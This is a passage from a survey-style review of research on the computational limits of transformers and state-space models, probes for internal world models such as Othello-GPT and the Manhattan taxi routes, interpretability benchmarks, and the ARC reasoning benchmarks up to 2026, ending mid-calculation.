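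*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that S4 and Mamba are also within TC⁰. An early token's influence on the present state depends on the product of all the *A* matrices after it. In S4 these matrices are all the same, so the product is a power of one matrix. In Mamba they vary with the input but are diagonal, so multiplying them only requires multiplying the numbers on their diagonals, and the order makes no difference. Circuits of fixed depth can do both calculations, which is why these models are easy to run in parallel.

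They then trained small models to combine long sequences of operations. The task had three versions, each with 60 possible operations, so that only the structure of the operations differed. One version used rearrangements of five objects, another used addition modulo 60, and in the third, order mattered but TC⁰ circuits could still solve the problem. On the five-object version, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while an ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer at any length tested.

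The same three architectures also needed more layers on the third version, which the TC⁰ limit does not predict. Merrill and colleagues suggest that these networks may be able to compute only part of what is in TC⁰, or that they may be able to represent a solution that training fails to find.

The theory also suggested a fix. If *A*ᵢ can be any matrix and depends on the current token, each swap can have its own matrix, and the product of these matrices tracks the cups. After the researchers changed S4 in this way, one layer learned the five-object task at every length they tried, as the recurrent network had. It was unclear whether such a model would be practical at large scale.

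Gated DeltaNet, a later design now used in hybrids, is more economical. Its state is a matrix *S* that serves as a lookup table, and each token updates it with a key *k* (a vector of length 1) and a value *v*:

*S*ₜ = α(*I* − β*kk*ᵀ)*S*ₜ₋₁ + β*kv*ᵀ

*I* is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, α controls how fast old contents fade, and β controls how strongly the network writes. When α and β are both 1, the update replaces whatever the table held under *k* with *v*. This helps recall because a table of fixed size can hold pairs like A 4 and B 3.

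Whether the table can also handle swaps depends on β. With two cups and *k* = (1, −1)/√2, setting β to 2 gives the matrix *I* − β*kk*ᵀ the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which exchange the cups. Setting β to 1 makes both rows (½, ½), which average the cups so that they can no longer be told apart. Early versions kept β between 0 and 1. In 2025 Grazzi and colleagues proposed raising the upper limit to 2, which allows the matrix to have negative eigenvalues. Later work proved that, with this wider range, Gated DeltaNet can solve any tracking problem that has a finite number of states, using numbers of fixed precision.

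### What written steps add

A transformer can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. After each swap it can write the new order of the cups ("C B A D E", then "C B E D A"), so each line depends only on the previous line and one swap. It runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the answer. Several groups have proved that a transformer that can write unlimited steps can compute anything a computer can.

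A transformer stays within TC⁰ if it writes only a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, according to the summary of the theory in *LED* (2026). The number of steps a task requires can also depend on the architecture. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that hybrids can sometimes use fewer steps than transformers, although the hybrid in the proof uses a restricted form of attention.

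Written notes can also help a model keep information that would otherwise be out of view. This is their main use in the artificial language studied in *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues, 2026). In one version of the language, a program colours a branching tree so that every node differs in colour from its parent, and the text consists only of the colours at the tips. A model that can see only a small part of the text at a time soon produces sequences that no properly coloured tree could have. The researchers proved that a model can generate the language exactly if it keeps notes whose size grows with the logarithm of the text's length, and small trained transformers matched the prediction. This doesn't conflict with the limit on a logarithmic number of steps, because the model reads and updates its notes throughout the text.

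Experiments on pretrained models also support the case for written steps. Altabaa and colleagues gave five models tasks such as counting, looking up items in a list and finding paths in a graph. With reasoning switched off, the models reliably solved the largest versions of only two kinds of task, both of which involve checking whether a particular item is present. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at that size.

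### Do worst-case limits matter?

The TC⁰ result concerns a single network that must be right on every input of any length. Critics can reply that real inputs are short. A network with enough layers can follow every sequence of swaps up to some length, and a large one can memorise many cases. Gaitonde and colleagues point out that trained networks may also do worse than the theory allows, because training may never find a network that solves a problem even if one exists.

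Altabaa and colleagues tested how well seven such theories predict which of 19 tasks transformers learn. They worked out what each theory implies for each task, trained small transformers on the tasks, and counted a task as learned if any run reached the required accuracy at the largest input size. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. The transformers failed on the only two tasks that TC⁰ ruled out, both about finding connections in graphs, but learned only eight of the 17 it allowed.

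The transformers failed at the two graph tasks, as predicted, but the predicted limit applies only as inputs grow, so it can't explain failures on graphs of eight nodes. They also failed at parity, the light-switch problem, which is in TC⁰ and so isn't ruled out by the limit. After training on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, they got only 50 to 59 per cent of a sample of those same examples right. A theory Hahn and Rofin proposed in 2024 fits these results better. They showed that functions are hard for transformers to learn when flipping any one bit of the input changes the answer, as it does in parity.

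Other predictions failed because the theories simplified attention too much. Theories that assume each attention head selects a single token wrongly predicted that transformers could not learn to decide whether most bits in a string are 1. A theory called C-RASP treats attention as counting over all earlier tokens. It agreed with 16 of the 19 results, more than any other theory, but ruled out the pattern completion that induction heads perform. Small transformers learned this task, and some trained on sequences of up to 32 tokens could do it on sequences of 256. A better theory therefore has to let attention both average over many tokens and select tokens by content.

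Worst-case limits can be defended as a guide to what to test. Without the theory, hardly anyone would have compared five-object rearrangements with another set of 60 operations, and the predicted need for extra layers did appear in networks of ordinary depth. Merrill and colleagues also used the theory to identify which versions of realistic tasks are hard. Tracking a chess game is as hard as the five-cup problem if each move is given only as its starting and finishing squares, but it may be easier in standard notation, which also names the piece.

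### From synthetic tests to large models

Models that did badly on the recall test also did badly on repeated phrases in real documents, which links the test directly to ordinary text. Evidence on state tracking in large models is more recent and less encouraging. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced StateBench, which has four kinds of update to a set of variables, in sequences of up to 64,000. The researchers first trained networks of 275 million parameters directly on the task, with 8 to 256 updates per sequence.

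| Type of update | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a constant once | Fails on much longer sequences | Right at all lengths | Right at all lengths |
| Replace a value with a new one | Fails on much longer sequences | Right at all lengths | Right at all lengths |
| Add to the current value | Fails on much longer sequences | Right at all lengths | Right at all lengths |
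| Swap two variables | Does not fully learn even the training lengths | Right only at training lengths | Right up to about 10 times the training length |

Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet behaved much like Gated DeltaNet alone. The swap results fit the theory, since only the version with β up to 2 handled longer sequences. The third row was surprising because Grazzi and colleagues had proved that networks of this general kind cannot solve parity without negative eigenvalues, and adding to a value that wraps around at a maximum is a similar task. But their proof assumed exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Prompted by the result, the researchers constructed a Gated DeltaNet with β no greater than 1 that solves parity by using rounding. Nobody has shown that the trained networks use the same method.

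Hybrids' advantage on swaps did not carry over to pretrained models. The researchers compared Olmo-3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, with a hybrid version whose β can reach 2. Without training on StateBench, both got only about 90 per cent right when values were replaced. On swaps, both did no better than guessing at any length, even though the hybrid's architecture can solve the task. Pretraining had evidently not taught the hybrid to do so. Small models could also be almost perfect on a sequence in one format and near chance when the same sequence described changes to spreadsheet cells. A low score may therefore reflect an unfamiliar format as well as weak state tracking.

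These tasks are probably somewhat relevant to code. The researchers counted the steps in a set of Python programs at which changing a variable could affect the final output, and many programs were about as sensitive as the harder StateBench sequences. They don't know how much this sensitivity contributes to differences between architectures on ordinary programming tasks.

Leading models do better. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 did well when variables stayed constant or took new values, but their accuracy on additions and swaps fell to chance as inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. A model could solve these problems by correctly writing down the variables after each update, so the limit on what a model can compute in a single pass doesn't fully explain the failures.

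## Tests for a model of the world inside the network, 2022 to 2026

A model that loses track of swapped variables may lack a good representation of them, or it may have one and use it badly. Success doesn't settle whether a model has such a representation either. The critics who called language models "stochastic parrots" doubted that the models represent what a text is about. Others suspected that learning to predict well leads a network to form a world model, an internal representation of the situation behind the text. To test this, researchers used board games and street maps, where they knew the exact situation at every step.

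### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times after a player places it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was given only as a list of the squares played, without the board or the rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised the games, the researchers chose one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained again. The error rate on unseen games was only 0.02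 per cent.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the network's activations. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong. A nonlinear probe, a small network with a hidden layer, got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe got about 26 per cent wrong.

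To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network computed legal moves from this internal board, its new predictions should have been legal on the edited board. They averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, compared with 2.68 when the original predictions were scored against the edited board. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was not just recalling similar positions.

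Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board if it looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent. The players alternate, so "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. A linear probe for black would have to reverse its reading at every move, which a weighted sum can't do. Tracking "mine" and "yours" lets the network apply the same rule on every turn.

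With the new coding, Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, with 0.10 errors per position. But the internal board didn't explain everything, because late in a game the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board became readable. At that stage of the game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough.

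### What a probe can show

A probe learns from examples, so it may learn to do the task itself. A powerful enough probe could work out an Othello board from activations that recorded only the list of moves, so high accuracy alone would not show that the network represents the board.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an LSTM language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. As a control, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always have tag 17. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

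| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes did equally well on parts of speech, but the large nonlinear one could memorise random tags almost as well. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The random-tag control could also change which layer appears to store them. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

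Control tasks assume that success on random tags is due entirely to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after a new kind of probe scored 74 per cent on random tags, which made it look unselective although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Researchers still use control tasks. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports near-perfect probes on simple tracking tasks, while controls with shuffled labels did no better than a baseline that used only the position in the sequence.

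Othello-GPT has held up fairly well against these doubts. The original nonlinear probe failed on an untrained network, and a linear probe later succeeded. Both results make it unlikely that the nonlinear probe computed the board itself, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still raises. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a stricter baseline, which predicts each square from who played there and how long ago, without working out any flips. Against this baseline, the evidence for a world model is strongest when the probe codes discs as "mine" or "yours".

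### Do two routes lead to the same place?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for world models using behaviour alone. They first showed why legal moves are poor evidence of a world model. In their example, two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

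Their alternative comes from automata theory. A finite automaton is a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a taxi on a street grid. Under the Myhill-Nerode theorem, any two distinct states of a minimal automaton differ in which sequences of moves they allow. The shortest sequence that tells them apart may be long, so a test that looks only one move ahead can miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues derived two metrics from this:

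- Compression tests whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state.
- Distinction tests whether, after sequences that lead to different states, it accepts the continuations that are legal from only one of them.

A model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01.

They applied the metrics to transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and one from random walks.

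| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models scored close to perfect on making legal turns (the scores are rounded), and the first found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips. But the first two usually failed to tell different states apart, and even the random-walk model treated two routes to the same state alike only about half the time.

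Vafa and colleagues then tried to reconstruct a street map from each model's routes. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. To test whether occasional mistakes by the model explained this, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the real map. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the actual street map of Manhattan.

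The models also failed more often when detours forced them off their routes. The share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 69 per cent when random legal turns replaced 1 per cent of its turns, and to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The random-walk model did much better with three-quarters of its turns replaced: 74 per cent of its routes were valid when the detours were random, and 51 per cent when each detour was the legal turn the model had given the lowest probability.

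Large language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21. Other researchers have since used the taxi routes as a benchmark. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tests a training objective on them and reports that when the model treated equivalent routes more alike, it separated different states slightly less precisely. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes adversarial sequences instead, partly because the original metrics depend on the choice of probability threshold.

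### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the same random-walk model. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. A separate probe, given the model's state and a legal turn, predicted the next intersection correctly 89 per cent of the time.

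They also edited the model's representation of the taxi's position. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the vector for its current intersection and added the vector for another intersection that was also one move away but required a different turn. The model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 trials. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8 per cent of trials when they used vectors for random intersections.

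The model's internal map was accurate, but the model sometimes misrepresented its position on it. It stored more than 4,500 intersections as vectors that varied mostly along about 244 dimensions, so the vectors overlapped. If the signal for the true position weakened, the vector for another intersection could become stronger and lead to an illegal turn. This happened most on long journeys when the destination was still far away. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of the training data but 5.4 per cent of the test that Vafa and colleagues had used to draw their map.

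The compression metric had also measured something other than what it was meant to measure. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection for both routes, including 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The model still had the right position at the start of the continuation but lost track of it during the harder journey.

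Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and success under detours from 63 to 72 per cent. The model was still unreliable, as Vafa and colleagues had found, but the internal evidence overturned their explanation that it lacked a coherent map.

That explanation fits the other two models better. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17 per cent in the one trained on altered lengths. This weakness was not visible in the earlier probe's scores of 91 and 92 per cent, perhaps because they were averaged over examples from rides, so busy intersections counted more than rarely visited ones.

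### Carrying a world model over to a new task

A model might represent the world well enough for its original task but not use that representation when it learns another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from geometric patterns, but Newton's laws also gave the forces behind them. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

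The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. To find the law implied by the model's predictions, the researchers used a program that searches for formulas. It found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

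The more general version of their test measures inductive bias, which is how a learner fills in what its examples leave open. They trained a model on many small datasets in which the right answer depended only on the true state, such as the Othello board. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and often different answers for different boards. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 on the first requirement and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84.

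The trained models instead tended to group together boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained them to output the whole board, the models often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. Pretraining had required them to predict only the moves. This is consistent with the edits to Othello-GPT, which showed only that the network used its internal board to predict moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model. Intersections with the same legal turns had similar vectors, which was useful because the model often still made a legal turn when it confused two of them.

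In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure in the planet experiment to how it represented space. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin began training with a random vector, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the trained vectors and found only an imprecise map of positions. Without accurate positions, the model could not compute distances, which the law of gravity requires.

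They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The new transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force. If the time step is short, Newton's laws can predict the next position from only the last two, whereas a model given a long history can simply continue the curve. The 2025 result therefore applies to one design, not to transformers in general.

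### Which abilities a benchmark draws on

Researchers have also used evidence from inside the network to check benchmarks. If a benchmark is valid only when the ability it is meant to measure causes the score, disabling that ability should lower the score. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten popular benchmarks and ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, quantitative reasoning and recall of stored knowledge.

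For each ability, they had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They estimated how much each of a model's parameters mattered for those questions by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss, which measures how sensitive the loss is to that parameter. They then set the top 1.024 per cent of parameters in the model's feed-forward layers to zero and ran the benchmarks again. Their impact score for an ability is

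(original accuracy − accuracy after disabling) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

For example, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.3 per cent on GSM8K, where guessing would score zero. After Kim and colleagues disabled the parameters for quantitative reasoning, it scored 74.2 per cent, an impact of about 0.04. Disabling the parameters for recalling details of a passage had a slightly larger impact, 0.05.

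GSM8K depended most on stored knowledge and on understanding how things in a passage relate. LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, depended more on reasoning about time and everyday causes than on deduction. Disabling stored knowledge raised the LogiQA score by a point or two, perhaps because outside facts make some wrong answers look plausible.

These profiles are only suggestive. Ten specialists matched the questions to the intended abilities 92 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show that the parameters selected for an ability serve only that ability. All the questions were multiple choice and came from the same model, so some of the parameters may help with the format instead. The main results also don't include a comparison with disabling the same number of parameters at random, which would show how much of a three-point drop comes from general damage to the model. Like the original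 benchmark, the method depends on the validity of its questions, because it uses a new set of them to identify each ability.

### Benchmarks for explanations

Interpretability methods can disagree about which parts of a network matter, so they need testing too. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for this purpose. One half tests methods for finding circuits. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". A method proposes the connections responsible, and the benchmark replaces the values on all the others with values from a sentence that has a different answer. If the circuit is right, the model's preference for "Mary" should survive. The score is called faithfulness:

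faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other, and "nothing" means that the benchmark has replaced every connection. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the whole model's preference.

Because a larger circuit can reproduce more of the model's behavior, Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and calculated the average distance from 1. On the "Mary" task with GPT-2, the distance was 0.75 for random circuits and 0.02 for circuits found by the best method, which replaces the value on one connection at a time and measures the effect.

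Faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a method finds the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues also tested methods on a network they had trained to contain a known circuit. They scored each method by how well it ranked the circuit's connections above the rest, with guessing expected to score 0.5. The method that did best on GPT-2 scored 0.28, while the best method on this network scored 0.81. The first method is slower, and the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain its low score.

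The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a particular quantity inside a model, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. A researcher takes the activations that supposedly hold the carry and replaces them with those from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. The model should then answer 32 instead of 42. The best method got the predicted answer 65 per cent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, and no method exceeded 44 per cent in the smaller Gemma-2. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into interpretable features, did no better on this half than the individual values in the activations.

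A low score on the carry task may mean that the method missed the carry or that the model doesn't add by carrying. The benchmark depends on the researchers having described the model's procedure accurately enough to compare methods. It also counts only items that the model answers correctly, so it doesn't test explanations of mistakes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved scores on this half in a later competition. But a more flexible method may construct the quantity instead of finding it, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang raised.

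Researchers could use internal evidence to tell whether the taxi model lacked a map or had one and misused it, because they already had the street map and knew which intersections to look for. They could then edit the model's internal representation of its position and predict the next turn. Nobody has a comparable list of the states a model should pass through when it solves a word problem. A researcher has to propose a list first, and if the search fails, either the list or the search method may be wrong.

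## Tests built to tell reasoning from recall, 2024 to 2026

Even when researchers can't identify the steps of reasoning inside a model, they can rule out recall of the answer if it solves a problem whose answer it can't have memorised. Critics had long suspected that language models mostly retrieve patterns from their training text. Researchers tested this with puzzles that each follow a new rule, familiar questions with changed details, and puzzles whose length they could control.

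### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to measuring a machine's intelligence by its skill at particular tasks, such as chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used more general abilities to learn it. But a developer can give a program the same skill by building in knowledge of the game or supplying unlimited practice. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A simplified form of the measure for one task is

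intelligence ∝ (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is what it learns from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from the practice ones. The full measure is an average over a range of tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

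To test for this, Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. One rule completes a symmetrical pattern, and another extends a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three attempts to produce its partner exactly. The rules use only ideas that Chollet considered close to innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and basic geometry. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 private so that developers could not prepare for them.

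Chollet had not established that ARC scores predict success at anything else, and he called his claims about what a solver could do "highly speculative". He also thought the format was too restrictive, and that a better test would let the test-taker try things and get feedback, then score the test-taker by how much feedback it needed.

GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o 5 per cent in 2024, although brute-force searches through simple programs had reached up to 50 per cent. Chollet explained this by comparing a language model to a store of small programs learned from human writing. On his theory, the model retrieves and runs the program that matches a prompt but can't combine programs into a new one when a task requires it, so a larger model of the same kind would still fail.

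### o3's result in December 2024

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 ended the run of low scores. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported a preview version's results on 100 non-public puzzles in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It later recalculated the costs using the price of o3-pro, a related model.

| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
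| Lower compute | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Higher compute | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

Paying a person to solve a puzzle cost about $5.

Chollet concluded that o3, unlike earlier GPT models, could adapt to tasks it had never seen. He still thought that making GPT-4 larger would not have been enough, but he gave up the idea that systems built on language models can't recombine what they know. He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, each of which works like a program written in ordinary language. He presented this as speculation, since OpenAI had not described how o3 worked.

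The score is also hard to interpret because OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75 per cent of ARC's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version that hadn't been trained on them for comparison. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

ARC limits the examples a test-taker sees in each puzzle, but not what a language model has already learned from trillions of tokens. In 2019 Chollet had advised against using such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. o3's score is good evidence that it could solve unfamiliar puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it learns as efficiently as a person, which Chollet's definition of intelligence requires.

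### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

By the time of o3's result, the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, had known weaknesses. Most required only one or two steps of reasoning, and a program with enough computing power could solve many by brute-force search, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) describes a replacement that kept the grids but had fewer puzzles that near-trivial methods could solve. The new puzzles combined more steps, and people took about 300 seconds on each instead of 30. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent, at $0.20 per puzzle. A year later the winner scored 91.25 per cent, and four teams passed 85 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

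*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a larger change, replacing the fixed puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. The score for each level depends on the number of actions:

score = (*h*/*a*)²

where *h* is a human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the model took. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets only a quarter of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. This is close to the interactive test Chollet had wanted in 2019, and it measures efficiency more directly than the original puzzles did.

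The results depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep notes from one move to the next. A second harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses the history when it gets too long.

| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
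| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The first two figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the GPT-6 Astra figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal.

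Some of the early failure was due to the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with settings that preserve reasoning and compress the history, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues got 99 per cent on the public games from Claude models by having them write each game's rules as a program and check it against what had happened, though they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. The models themselves also improved, with scores on the standard harness rising from 7.78 to 62.7 per cent in about two months. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, so it also met the efficiency standard that o3 had left open, at least when one counts actions and ignores pretraining.

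### What happened to Chollet's theory

Benchmark scores can't confirm or refute a definition, but they can test the predictions Chollet also made. His claim about models like GPT-4 held up, since none of them did well on ARC. The results from o3 contradicted his broader claim that language models can't adapt to new tasks, and he revised it.

In 2019 Chollet had also expected a solver to work by generating and testing programs. The evidence for this was weak in 2024, when nobody outside OpenAI could see how o3 worked. It is better now. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system in which agents write programs for the grid puzzles, test them and revise the results. It scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, though Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single component. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra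 recorded the rules of each game in a compact notation it had invented.

ARC Prize designs each new version of the benchmark around tasks that people find easy and current AI finds hard, so a low score at launch partly results from how the designers chose the tasks. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, should appear in early 2027 and will test whether models can invent new ideas. In 2024 Chollet gave a stopping condition: artificial general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This could happen in principle, but no single benchmark result can show that it has.

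ARC's validity also remains in doubt. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2. This result supports the worry because such a small model is unlikely to have much general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the original puzzles to test whether a model that produces the right grid has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related tasks.

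### Changing the details of a familiar question

Altering a question that models already answer correctly is easier than inventing a thousand new puzzles. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to add 27 and 62, first in ordinary arithmetic, where the answer is 89, and then in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and gives 100. GPT-4 did better than chance on the base-9 questions but much worse than on the ordinary ones.

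The best-known test of this kind, Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K into templates. A program filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. The solution steps stayed the same, so a model that reasons through the problem should do about equally well on every version, while one that had partly memorised the originals should do worse on the new ones.

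Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, fell from 87 per cent on the original 100 questions to an average of 79.1 per cent, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95 to 94.9. Scores also varied from one set of 100 questions to the next.

The researchers then added a clause that sounded relevant but made no difference to the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini lost about 65 points on such questions, GPT-4o lost 32 and o1-preview lost 17.5. Showing the models eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause hardly helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current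 models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, argued that chance could explain much of the first result. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting any question right. Its score on a set of 100 will vary with a standard deviation of

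√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

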